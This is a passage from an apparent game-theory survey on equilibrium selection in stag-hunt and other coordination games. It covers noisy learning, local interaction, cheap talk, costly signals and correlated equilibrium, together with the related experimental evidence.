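where η measures the noise. The hunter picks each option half the time when they pay the same, and chooses the better one almost always when η is close to zero.

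A hunter who switches to Hare when everyone hunts stag loses 1, while one who switches to Stag when everyone hunts hare loses 4. Under logit choice with η at 0.2, hunters at Stag make a mistake about 0.7 per cent of the time, and hunters at Hare about twice in a billion choices. This is the opposite of the pattern that made Stag stable, in which Bergin and Lipman's hunters are careful at Stag because they are doing well there. Under logit choice, people are careful where they would lose a lot by deviating, which in this game is at Hare.

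Suppose that hunters revise their choices one at a time. To move the group from all-Hare to the 80 per cent threshold, about 80 hunters have to switch to Stag by mistake. The first loses 4 and the last almost nothing, so they lose about 160 in total. To move it from all-Stag to the threshold, about 20 hunters have to switch to Hare by mistake, and they lose about 10 in total. When η is small, the probability of each sequence of mistakes is roughly e^(−total loss/η), so the group is far less likely to leave all-Hare than all-Stag. The ratio of the two totals is 16 to 1, the same as the ratio of the products of losses that Harsanyi and Selten used to define risk dominance.

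In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) showed that a large population playing a symmetric two-by-two coordination game ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever the odds of a mistake depend only on how much payoff it loses and not on which option is the mistaken one. Constant mutation rates and logit choice both have this symmetry. Blume also proved the converse that, for any noise of the kind he studied that lacks this symmetry, the population ends up at the other equilibrium in some coordination game.

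In 1998, Van Damme and Weibull modelled mistakes as a trade-off between the payoff a mistake loses and the effort of avoiding it. In their model, players make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result depends on players considering payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not on the effort itself.

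Experiments give some support to the idea that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes lower their payoff more. In the follow-up to Battalio and colleagues' stag hunts, a stronger incentive made people more likely to choose a best response, which a constant mutation rate can't explain. It is less clear that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. In the minimum-effort game, some players deviate on purpose by raising their effort to encourage a partner, and they have no similar reason to lower it.

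### Learning by muddling through

In the models so far, people intend to choose the better option and occasionally fail. Binmore and Samuelson, in "Muddling Through", built the noise into the learning itself. Their agents don't calculate best responses at all:

1. At random moments, an agent thinks about the average payoff they have recently earned, which includes some good or bad luck.
2. If it is at least as high as a fixed aspiration level, the agent carries on as before.
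3. If it falls short, the agent abandons the current strategy and copies someone chosen at random from the population. Very occasionally, the agent makes a copying mistake and adopts the other strategy, which is the only kind of mutation in the model.

A strategy that pays well can still disappoint someone who has been unlucky, so people sometimes give up the better option. Let a_X(k) be the probability that a person using X abandons it when a share k of the population uses X, and define a_Y(k) in the same way for Y. In a large population with rare mutations, nearly everyone uses X nearly all the time if

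∫₀¹ ln a_Y(k) dk > ∫₀¹ ln a_X(k) dk

and nearly everyone uses Y if the inequality is reversed.

The logarithms appear because the population changes one person at a time. The ratio of the time it spends with one more user of X to the time it spends in its current state is roughly a_Y(k)/a_X(k). To compare the two ends of the range, we multiply these ratios for every step between them, which is the same as adding their logarithms.

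In Binmore and Samuelson's example, a person using X abandons it with probability 0 if the opponents use X and 0.75 if they use Y. A person using Y abandons it with probability 0.25 if the opponents use X and 0.5 if they use Y. Everyone using X is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because when the opponents are evenly split, a person using X is as likely to abandon it as a person using Y.

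| Share using X | Chance of abandoning X | Chance of abandoning Y | Ratio of Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.26 | 7 |

The integral is −1 for Y and about −1.29 for X. The difference is ln(4/3), so in a population of N people the odds favour X by (4/3)^N, which is about 3 trillion when N is 100. This advantage is so large that X still wins even if a small change in the payoffs makes Y risk-dominant.

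The two basins of attraction are equally wide, but the basin of X is deeper. When nearly everyone uses X, hardly anyone gives it up, and those who try Y soon abandon it. When nearly everyone uses Y, half of those who reconsider still give it up. In the model with simultaneous mutations, the population jumps from one basin into the other, so only the width matters. In this model, the population has to "swim upstream", as Binmore and Samuelson put it, so the strength of the pull back toward the equilibrium matters too.

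In the stag hunt, we can assume that the chance of abandoning an option is proportional to how far its average payoff falls below 5. If a share k of hunters hunt stag and a hare is worth h, a stag hunter switches with probability 1 − k and a hare hunter with probability (5 − h)/5. The condition then favours Stag if h is below about 3.16, whereas risk dominance favours Stag only if h is below 2.5. Hunters who muddle through would therefore hunt stag when a hare is worth 3, but they would still hunt hare in the running example.

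The advantage of Stag shrinks if people often change their minds for reasons unrelated to the game. If hunters who reconsider have a 50 per cent chance of giving up their current option regardless of payoffs, and otherwise behave as before, the boundary falls to about 2.64. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that risk dominance is a better guide to relatively unimportant games, where payoffs have little influence on what people do. Risk dominance also predicts the outcome again as the learning rule approaches best response.

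Their model favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium most when the safe option has a higher payoff against someone taking the risk than against someone playing safe. They note that in experiments by Paul Straub, the risk-dominant equilibrium was the most common one in seven of eight games, and the exception was the only game with this feature. Two of Battalio and colleagues' three games also have it, and people moved away from Stag more slowly in those two. These experiments were much too short to test predictions about the ultralong run, but they suggest that which equilibrium players reach depends on more than the width of its basin of attraction.

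Binmore and Samuelson also asked where the aspiration level comes from. It can't always equal the payoff people get, because aspiring to the payoff of the better equilibrium can make people switch strategies so often that they end up at the other one, while aspiring to the lower payoff can make them switch rarely enough to reach the better one. They let learning rules with different aspirations compete. If luck is normally distributed, a person with lower aspirations spends more time using the better strategy, so aspirations keep falling and the population eventually returns to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If extreme luck is common enough, aspirations can stop falling before the population returns there, and either equilibrium may survive.

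Noisy learning can also shorten the wait for a population to switch to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Binmore and Samuelson considered a population of 100 people with a mutation rate of 0.001, where the risk-dominant strategy becomes a best response once 33 people use it. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods if the switch depends on simultaneous mutations, but about 3 × 10⁵ periods with noisy learning.

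The difference arises because a muddling population needs only one mutation, to reintroduce the strategy that nobody is using. After that, ordinary bad luck and imitation can move the population to the other equilibrium. Halving the mutation rate therefore roughly doubles the wait in this model, but multiplies it by more than 8 billion in a model where 33 people must mutate at once. A larger muddling population still takes much longer to switch, because more people have to abandon the better-paying option before the other one starts to pay more.

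### Neighbours in a circle

Everyone in these populations is equally likely to meet everyone else. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) studied how the results depend on who meets whom. In the simplest version of his model, people stand in a circle and play only with their two neighbors.

Suppose 100 hunters in a circle all hunt stag, and only some of them reconsider their choice in any period. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare expects 2.5 from Stag and 4 from Hare. If one hunter switches to Hare by mistake, a neighbour who then reconsiders will also switch. The first hunter may switch back before either neighbour reconsiders, but once two adjacent hunters have chosen Hare, neither wants to change. Their outer neighbours then switch, and Hare spreads around the whole circle.

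Returning from Hare to Stag takes many more mutations. A hunter chooses Stag only if both neighbours do, and any two adjacent hare hunters are enough to spread Hare again. At least 50 of the 100 hunters would have to mutate to break up every such pair.

With a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, somebody in the circle mutates about once every ten periods. In the mixed population, the probability of the 21 simultaneous mutations needed to leave Stag is about 2 × 10⁻⁴² per period. A larger circle doesn't slow the process, because the number of mutations needed to start it stays the same. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone mixes, while evolutionary forces may determine it among neighbours.

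Contact between neighbours also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. If hunters at Stag mutate with probability ε⁴ instead of ε, the one mutation that starts the spread of Hare is as unlikely as four ordinary mutations. Leaving Hare still takes at least 50 ordinary mutations. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains the general argument, due to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. Leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium takes more mutations as the population grows, but reaching it doesn't, so in a large enough circle moderate differences in mutation rates can't change the outcome.

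With more than two options, players in a circle can settle on a different equilibrium from players in a mixed population. When Boar was added to the stag hunt, a mixed population spent nearly all its time at Hare, although Boar risk-dominates each of the other options. In a circle, a hunter with one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting boar expects 4 from Hare and 4.25 from Boar, so a single boar hunter can start a change from Hare to Boar. A single mistake can't start a lasting change away from Boar, so the hunters end up there, and Boar also has the highest payoff. Weidenholzer reports a theorem that in any three-option game with two neighbours, an option that risk-dominates each of the others is stochastically stable.

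*Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) tested how arranging players in a circle affects a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. People in fixed groups of three quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours in a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, a later set of experiments, also found less coordination on the payoff-dominant equilibrium in circles than in closed groups. The size of the neighbourhood in a circle made no difference in the long run.

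These results fit Ellison's prediction, but repeated play may explain part of the contrast. In a closed group of three, your two partners respond only to you and to each other, so you have a good chance of leading them to the better equilibrium. In a circle, you have less influence over your neighbours because they also respond to people you never meet.

### Copying a lucky pair

In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), a small change in what people observe makes the payoff-dominant equilibrium stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob had assumed that people compare each option's average payoff across all possible meetings. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, each person meets one random partner per round, and people adopt the option that actually did better on average in that round.

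Suppose that 100 hunters are at Hare and two mutate to Stag. Their average payoff over all possible meetings is only 5/99, or about 0.05, so they switch back. But one time in 99 the two meet each other. Both then get 5 while everyone else gets 4, and the whole population copies them. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, this happens about once every 500 periods.

Leaving Stag takes at least 17 mutations, even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter. After 17 mutations, 83 stag hunters remain. Of these, 66 meet each other and earn 5, while 17 meet hare hunters and earn nothing. Their average is 3.98, just below the 4 from Hare. With 16 mutations, the average would still be above 4. Stag is therefore stochastically stable, although Hare is risk-dominant.

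The hunters reach the better equilibrium because they misread the evidence. Anyone who understood the game would see that the two stag hunters were lucky to meet, and that copying them is a good idea only if almost everyone else does too. People who don't know the payoff table, or don't realise they are playing a game, might learn this way, but the participants in most coordination experiments do know the table.

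Imitation can also favour Stag in a circle. Weidenholzer describes work with Carlos Alós-Ferrer in which each person copies the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. If hunters play only with the person on either side, the population still ends up at Hare. But if they play with three people on each side, Stag can spread. In a row of six stag hunters, each of the middle two has five partners hunting stag and earns 25 in total, while a hare hunter earns 6 × 4 = 24. The hare hunters next to the row can see this and switch. In smaller neighbourhoods, the stag hunters whom outsiders can see have too many hare hunters among their own partners to earn more than a hare hunter does.

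 With two people on each side, for example, they earn 15, compared with 16 from hunting hare.

### Fast change without neighbours

Large populations can change quickly when everyone mixes with everyone else, as well as on a circle. Kreindler and Young (2011) showed this in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, with expected waits comparable to those among neighbours. The very long waits arise when the noise is extremely small.

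In the stag hunt with logit choice, a little more noise can change the result. Suppose everyone starts with Stag, and in every round all hunters revise their choices in response to the previous round. The table shows the share hunting stag in a very large population.

| Round | Noise η = 0.2 | Noise η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 97% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 94% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 91% |
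| 4 | 99.2% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 31% |
| 7 | 99.2% | less than 0.1% |

With the lower noise, a few hunters always make mistakes, but the rest still find Stag worthwhile, and the population stops hunting stag only in the unlikely event that enough hunters make mistakes at once. With the higher noise, about 3 per cent choose Hare by mistake in the first round. This makes Stag slightly less attractive, so more people choose Hare in the next round, which makes Stag less attractive still, and so on until stag hunting collapses. The tipping point is a noise level of about 0.255, where hunters make mistakes about 2 per cent of the time when everyone else hunts stag. Above that level, the collapse doesn't depend on coincidence, so a larger population doesn't delay it.

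Later work extended the idea to social networks. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Young and Kreindler call the spread of an innovation fast if the expected wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size. They found that innovations spread fast in any network structure if their payoff advantage is large enough. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues also established an upper limit on the waiting time that holds for any network structure. Results that don't depend on the structure are useful because researchers rarely know exactly who is in contact with whom, and contacts keep changing.

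These results partly address the objection that stochastic stability takes too long to matter, but they don't apply to every game. At the lower noise level in the table, a large population's starting point still determines what we would observe.

### Attitudes to risk

People may also differ from the hunters in how they feel about risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied populations whose members don't simply compare average payoffs. Payoffs in this model are amounts of something, such as meat or money, and a person values an uncertain amount R at

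(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and represents a taste for risk. A negative β gives extra weight to bad ones and represents risk aversion. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

In the running stag hunt, Stag becomes the better choice when the share hunting stag exceeds

(e^(4β) − 1) / (e^(5β) − 1).

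This threshold is 94 per cent when β is −0.5, 80 per cent when β is close to zero, and 36 per cent when β is 1. It falls below one half, making Stag stochastically stable, when β is above about 0.66. At that value of β, a hunter is indifferent between a certain 4 and a coin toss for 5 or nothing. Most people would presumably take the 4, so Stag is stochastically stable in this game only if the hunters have an unusually strong taste for risk.

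Mohammadi and colleagues found the same pattern under both constant mutation rates and logit choice. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, strong enough risk-seeking favours the first and strong enough risk aversion favours the second. But if one equilibrium is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one, it is stochastically stable whatever the players' attitude to risk.

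For example, suppose two companies are choosing between software standards. Each earns 2 if both adopt the better standard, 1 if both adopt the other, and nothing if they choose differently. The worst case is the same for either choice, so a cautious company has no reason to prefer the inferior standard. The better one is worth choosing when the share of companies using it exceeds 1/(e^β + 2). This threshold is one third for companies that compare average payoffs, and it stays below one half however risk-averse they are.

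Risk attitudes may matter less in the laboratory than in this model. In Dal Bó and colleagues' stag hunt experiments, paying students in chances of winning a prize made no significant difference to their final choices.

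## Communication before play

So far, the players have had to coordinate without speaking to each other. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, regard being unable to talk as the exception, since people with a coordination problem can usually discuss it first. Cheap talk means messages sent before play that bind nobody and do not change payoffs.

In one example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a small town. Meeting at any of three equally good restaurants is worth 3 to each, while meeting at a poor diner by the railway station is worth only 1. If they can't talk, the station may be the focal point, as a station was in Schelling's New York example, so they meet at the diner and get 1 each. If Susan can tell Roberto which restaurant she is going to, they get 3 each. Talk does better here because people can fit what they say to the problem, whereas a focal point comes from their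 shared past and may not suit it.

### Why talk might do nothing

Adding a round of messages to a game does not remove any of its equilibria. If Roberto ignores everything Susan says, it doesn't matter what she says, and if her words are unrelated to her plans, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Two hunters could each announce Stag, ignore the other's announcement, and hunt hares.

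The usual refinements don't eliminate babbling, because they work from payoffs and cheap messages have no direct effect on payoffs (Crawford 1998, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*).

Farrell and Rabin's answer is that people who share a language don't treat each other's words as noise. They start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask whether the speaker would have a reason to say it if it were false. Two properties matter for a message about the speaker's own plans:

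- A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise.

Susan's announcement has both properties. If Roberto believes her, he will go to that restaurant, so she wants to go there too. And if she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to the wrong place.

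A promise to work hard on a joint project may give the other partner no reason to believe it. Suppose Susan and Roberto get 7 each if both make a high effort and 6 each if both make a low one. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better with low effort whatever the other does. Susan would break her promise even if Roberto believed it, and she would like him to work hard whatever she plans to do herself.

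### Aumann's objection

In the stag hunt, a promise can have one property without the other. Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with a game that Farrell and Rabin retell as a hunt by Artemis and Calliope.

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. Her statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits herself. She then gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits. Artemis would say the same thing whatever she intended, so Aumann concluded that her statement conveys no information.

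Calliope should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5 per cent sure that Artemis will too. Suppose that before they speak she puts the chance at 70 per cent. If Artemis would promise to hunt stag whatever she intended to do, then after hearing the promise Calliope still puts the chance at 70 per cent, and she hunts rabbits.

The running stag hunt is different because Hare yields 4 whatever the other hunter does. Someone who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by misleading the other, so even a slight dislike of lying might keep them honest. Suppose again that the listener starts 70 per cent confident that the speaker will hunt stag, and that half of those who plan to hunt hare say so and the other half say "Stag". After hearing "Stag", the listener's confidence rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82 per cent, just above the 80 per cent required for hunting stag.

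Aumann's argument helped persuade Harsanyi to drop payoff dominance from his theory, according to a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000).

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that whether Aumann is right depends on when the speaker decides what to do. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits and then chooses her words, Aumann is right. But if she speaks first, decides afterwards, and thinks Calliope will believe her promise to hunt stag, her best choice is to keep it, and Calliope would be right to believe her. Belief in the promise can therefore be self-fulfilling in Aumann's game, though this doesn't prove that Calliope will believe it, since distrust is just as consistent.

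Farrell and Rabin also apply the distinction to price-fixing. Suppose one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices, and that each return to competing if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, following this plan is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that intends to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. By Aumann's argument, such talk should be harmless. Antitrust law does not treat it as harmless, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence and common sense generally support the law.

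### One speaker or two

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross ran the best-known experiments on messages about intentions. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989) compared play without messages, with a message from one player, and with simultaneous messages from both. *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) made the same comparison in two other games, one of them a stag hunt. The safe option in the stag hunt always paid 800, and the risky option paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. These payoffs are 200 times those in the running stag hunt. The table gives the percentage of pairs who matched in the battle of the sexes and the percentage who both chose the risky option in the stag hunt. The stag hunt figures come from the last 11 of 22 rounds.

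| Game | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 41 | 95 | 55 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 53 | 90 |

Players coordinated much better with one speaker in the battle of the sexes and with two in the stag hunt. Crawford attributes this difference to what players need from talk in each game. In the battle of the sexes, they need a way to decide whose favourite to choose. When only one player could speak, pairs nearly always ended up at the speaker's favourite. If both speak at once, each may name their own favourite, which leaves the choice unsettled. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass.

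Farrell had worked out in 1987 how much two-way talk could help. In his model, both players announce an event at the same time. If they name the same one, they go there. Otherwise they fall back on the mixed equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, 3 for meeting at your own favourite and 1 for meeting at the other's, that gives each player 0.75. Conceding in the announcement would secure an agreement if the other player holds out, but holding out might win 3. In equilibrium these balance when each player announces their own favourite 90 per cent of the time:

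0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

One round of talk raises each player's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.975, and the chance of meeting from 37.5 to about 49 per cent. More rounds push the payoff towards 1 but never past it. A player would get 1 by giving in at once, and each would average 2 if they tossed a coin to decide where to meet. In the experiment, players matched 63 per cent of the time after three rounds of two-way messages, and 55 per cent after one round. Crawford considers the results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts.

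In the stag hunt, the players already agree on which outcome is best, but each needs reassurance that the other will go along with it. Receiving a message reassures a player more than sending one. Ellingsen and Östling derive this in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* by assuming that players use level-k reasoning, in which each expects the other to think one step less than they do, and that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

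With one speaker, the running stag hunt then goes as follows:

1. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random whatever they hear. Hare is the better choice against such a listener, so the speaker plans to hunt hare and honestly says so.
2. A level-1 listener believes the message and makes the same choice as the speaker.
3. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe the message, so they say "Stag" and hunt stag. Higher levels do the same.

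When only one player speaks, the outcome depends entirely on the speaker. If a share p of the population is at level 1 and everyone else is at a higher level, both players hunt stag with probability 1 − p. When both speak, one player above level 1 is enough for both to hunt stag, because that player says "Stag" and a level-1 partner believes it. Coordination on stag can fail only if both players are at level 1. Neither then has a firm plan, so each sends a random message and follows the one they receive, and both hunt stag a quarter of the time. The overall probability that both hunt stag is therefore 1 − ¾p².

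If 47 per cent of players were at level 1, these formulas would give 53 per cent with one speaker and 83 per cent with two, not far from the 53 and 90 per cent in the table. This fit is only limited evidence for the model, because the model describes people new to a game and the figures come from people who had already played 11 rounds. The model also implies the same behaviour in Aumann's game as in this one, since honest level-1 speakers don't try to exploit their listeners in either game.

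### Testing Aumann's argument

Clark, Kay and Sefton tested that implication with two-way messages. They repeated Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt and compared it with a game in which a player choosing the safe option earned 900 if the other took the risk and 700 if not. Charness reports that players announced the better option about equally often, 85 per cent of the time in the first game and 81 per cent in the second. But when both had announced it, they chose it 96 per cent of the time in the first game and only 50 per cent in the second. Players seem to have realised that the announcements were less reliable in the second game.

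The promises still had some effect. In the second game, players chose the better option 42 per cent of the time when they could send messages, compared with 19 per cent when they couldn't. The second game was also a little riskier, since the better option required 87.5 per cent confidence in the other player instead of 80. The difference in incentives to mislead may therefore not explain the whole gap between the games.

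Charness tested both Aumann's argument and Farrell's reply with 252 participants in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in each pair one player, the speaker, marked an intended choice on a slip of paper that went to the other, the listener. In all three of his stag hunts, a player who chose the safe option had a reason to mislead the other player, and one of the games used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In some sessions the speaker sent the message before choosing, while in others the speaker had to record a choice first, and the listener knew this. Charness also ran sessions without messages and sessions with a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives percentages.

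| Sessions | Speaker promised the better option | Both chose it | Both chose the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16 | 47 |
| Stag hunt, message then choice | 95 | 86 | 3 |
| Stag hunt, choice then message | 82 | 38 | 44 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79 | 2 | 82 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the "better option" is cooperation and the "safe option" is defection. Most speakers promised to cooperate and then didn't, so writing down a promise was not enough to make people keep it. In the stag hunt, speakers who promised the better option and then decided kept their word 94 per cent of the time, and listeners believed them just as often, so Aumann's argument fails badly here. Risk made little difference, although the confidence players needed ranged from 67 to 87.5 per cent across the three games.

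When speakers had to choose before sending their message, speakers and listeners followed a promise of the better option only about 57 per cent of the time. Two of the six groups chose the better option almost throughout, two quickly settled on the safe one, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, Charness's most cautious test could not detect a difference between this version and the one without messages. It did detect a difference between this version and the one with the message first, as Farrell had suggested. The order doesn't change any payoff, but Charness suggests that choosing first makes the speaker's possible motive for lying more obvious.

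The two experiments on Aumann's argument gave quite different results on how well talk works. To see whether the payoffs were the reason, Charness ran Clark, Kay and Sefton's payoffs with his own one-way procedure, and 84 per cent of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of computers, and what students in each place expected of each other. If the number of speakers is responsible, two-way talk works better than one-way talk in Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt but worse in Aumann's, and nobody has a well-supported explanation for that.

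### Messages in larger groups

Without communication, large groups usually fail to reach the best equilibrium in the minimum-effort game. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play either this game or the median-effort game for eight rounds. In some sessions, each player first sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate planned effort, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. The table shows how many groups had a majority choosing 7, the effort level in the best equilibrium, by the end.

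| Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Median effort | 2 of 8 groups | 7 of 8 groups |
| Minimum effort | 0 of 4 groups | 6 of 8 groups |

Messages helped in the first round of the median game and in later rounds of the minimum game. In the median game, they raised the share of players choosing 7 in the first round from 29 to 54 per cent. In the minimum game, about 80 per cent chose 7 in the first round with or without messages. Without messages, in three of the four groups somebody chose 1, and effort then fell quickly. With messages, most groups recovered from a bad start, perhaps because each new set of announcements gave players reason to expect high effort again.

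Aumann's argument implies that talk should help less in the minimum game than in the median game. In the minimum game, a player who plans an effort of 4 would not be worse off if everyone else chose 7, so announcing 7 is not self-signaling. In the median game, the same player would be worse off if the median rose to 7, and so has a reason to be honest. Yet the eventual improvement was larger in the minimum game, where 86 per cent of the players who announced 7 in the first round went on to choose it.

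The two groups that failed in the minimum game look more like what Aumann had in mind. Many of their members announced 7 and then chose a lower number. One group settled around 4 and 5, while the other fell to 1. Members of the worse group earned $3.90 on average over the session, less than the average in any group without messages. Members of the most successful group earned the maximum of $10.40. When announcements stop matching behaviour, people who still believe them lose money, and the group can end up worse off than if its members had not communicated.

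### Signals that cost something

A player can also reveal a plan by giving something up. Suppose Rowena can either take a guaranteed 4.5 or join Colin in the stag hunt, and Colin sees that she has joined. Hunting hare would give her only 4, so joining makes sense only if she plans to hunt stag and is at least 90 per cent sure that he will too. If Colin works this out, he hunts stag. Inferring a player's later plans from what they have already chosen is called forward induction.

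Rowena's decision to join is more convincing than a promise because joining would have been a mistake if she planned to hunt hare. This works only if she gives up enough by joining. In Aumann's game, turning down 7.5 would prove little. She would have to turn down more than 8, since a player who hunts hare can still get 8 if the other player is deceived into hunting stag.

Crawford describes a 1993 experiment in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil gave players a chance to send such a signal. In each round, 18 people bid for nine places in the median-effort game. The asking price rose until at most nine bidders were left, and everyone learned the price before choosing an effort. Suppose the price reached $1.25. Players earn $1.30 each if everyone chooses 7 and at most $1.20 in any other equilibrium, so a bidder who pays $1.25 and expects equilibrium play must expect everyone to choose 7. Each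 winner knows that the other eight paid the same price and can draw the same conclusion.

Groups converged strongly on the best equilibrium after these auctions, and Charness notes that they never did so without an auction. Blume and Ortmann add that before a group had converged, its median effort tended to pay more than the auction price. Players almost never chose an effort that couldn't earn back what they had paid.

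Players can infer from the auction price what others expect, but the auction also selects for players who expect a high median, because they are willing to bid the most. Charness mentions this possible bias, which Jack Ochs had pointed out. A group of nine optimists might do well even if nobody inferred anything from the price.

A simpler principle, loss avoidance, may also explain part of the effect. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer changed the payoffs of the median game in later rounds so that players could make a profit only if the median was high. Groups moved to better equilibria when everyone knew about the change, but the median didn't move when each player knew only about their own payoffs. People apparently expect others to avoid choices that are sure to lose money, and they can do so without working out why anyone chose to take part.

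Waiting can also be a signal. In *Coordination via Delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) study games in which players can take the safe option immediately or wait and then choose. A player who waits signals an intention to choose the better option later. In the stag hunt, a hunter who sees that the other hasn't left to hunt hare could take this as a hopeful sign before committing to the stag.

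### The secret handshake

Messages can help even in a population whose members don't reason about each other. Arthur Robson showed in 1990 how this might happen through evolution. Suppose everyone hunts hare and there is some message, perhaps a gesture, that nobody uses. A few mutants start making the gesture. They hunt stag with anyone who makes it back and hunt hare with everyone else.

If these mutants are a share x of a large population whose members meet at random, they earn 5 with each other and 4 with everyone else, for an average of 4 + x. Everyone else earns 4. The mutants therefore do better however rare they are, and the gesture spreads until the whole population hunts stag. At 1 per cent of the population, the mutants would average 4.01, while equally rare ordinary stag hunters would average only 0.05.

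Robson called this a secret handshake. Several later theorists, whose work Blume and Ortmann summarise, used the idea to show that evolution with messages leads to efficient outcomes in many games. Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel, for example, showed that the efficient outcome is the only stable one when two players have completely common interests.

The handshake can fail if some hare hunters imitate it. Suppose a share y of the population are impostors, who make the gesture but always hunt hare. Stag hunters get nothing when they meet an impostor, so they average 4 + x − 4y and do better than hare hunters only if they outnumber impostors by more than four to one. Hare hunters earn the same whether or not they make the gesture, so impostors could become common by chance before any stag hunters appear. In Aumann's game, impostors would also gain by deceiving stag hunters, because a hare hunter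 gets 8 when the other player hunts stag and 7 otherwise.

Once a stag hunting population is established, impostors no longer do well, since they get 4 instead of 5 in the running example and 8 instead of 9 in Aumann's. In the prisoner's dilemma, impostors still gain. With the payoffs from the joint project, people who recognise each other and work hard get 7 each, but an impostor who meets one of them gets 8. Impostors spread until the gesture no longer identifies people who will work hard, and everyone ends up with 6.

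The handshake also needs a message that nobody else is using. If hare hunters choose at random among all the available messages, mutants cannot recognise each other. A larger set of possible messages makes it less likely that all of them are in use.

Blume and Ortmann looked for signs of secret handshakes in their groups. Half of the players changed their message at least once, as they might if they hoped a new pattern of messages would lead to better play. But the messages were numbers with an obvious meaning, so players didn't need to invent a code, and those who changed their message may just have changed their plans.

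### Traffic lights and recommendations

Players can also coordinate with the help of an outside signal, such as a traffic light or an announcement. Aumann built this into the definition of equilibrium in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, some device chooses a combination of strategies at random according to known probabilities and tells each player only their own part. The combination of device and players is in equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying when everyone else obeys. Write μ(s_i, s_−i) for the probability that the device recommends s_i to player i and s_−i to the others. The condition is

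Σ μ(s_i, s_−i) [u_i(s_i, s_−i) − u_i(s_i′, s_−i)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommendation s_i and every alternative s_i′, where the sum runs over everything the device might have told the others. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the recommendations to different players are independent of each other.

In the earlier crossroads game, both drivers stopping was as bad as both going. Suppose instead that if both stop, they lose only a little time sorting out who goes first. If only one goes, the other waits a long time, and if both go, they crash.

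| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to obey an ordinary traffic light if the other does. A driver who sees red gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going, while a driver who sees green gets 7 by going and 6 by stopping. If both are equally likely to get the green light, each averages 4.5. In the mixed equilibrium without a light, each stops two thirds of the time and averages 4.67, but they crash in one of every nine meetings on average.

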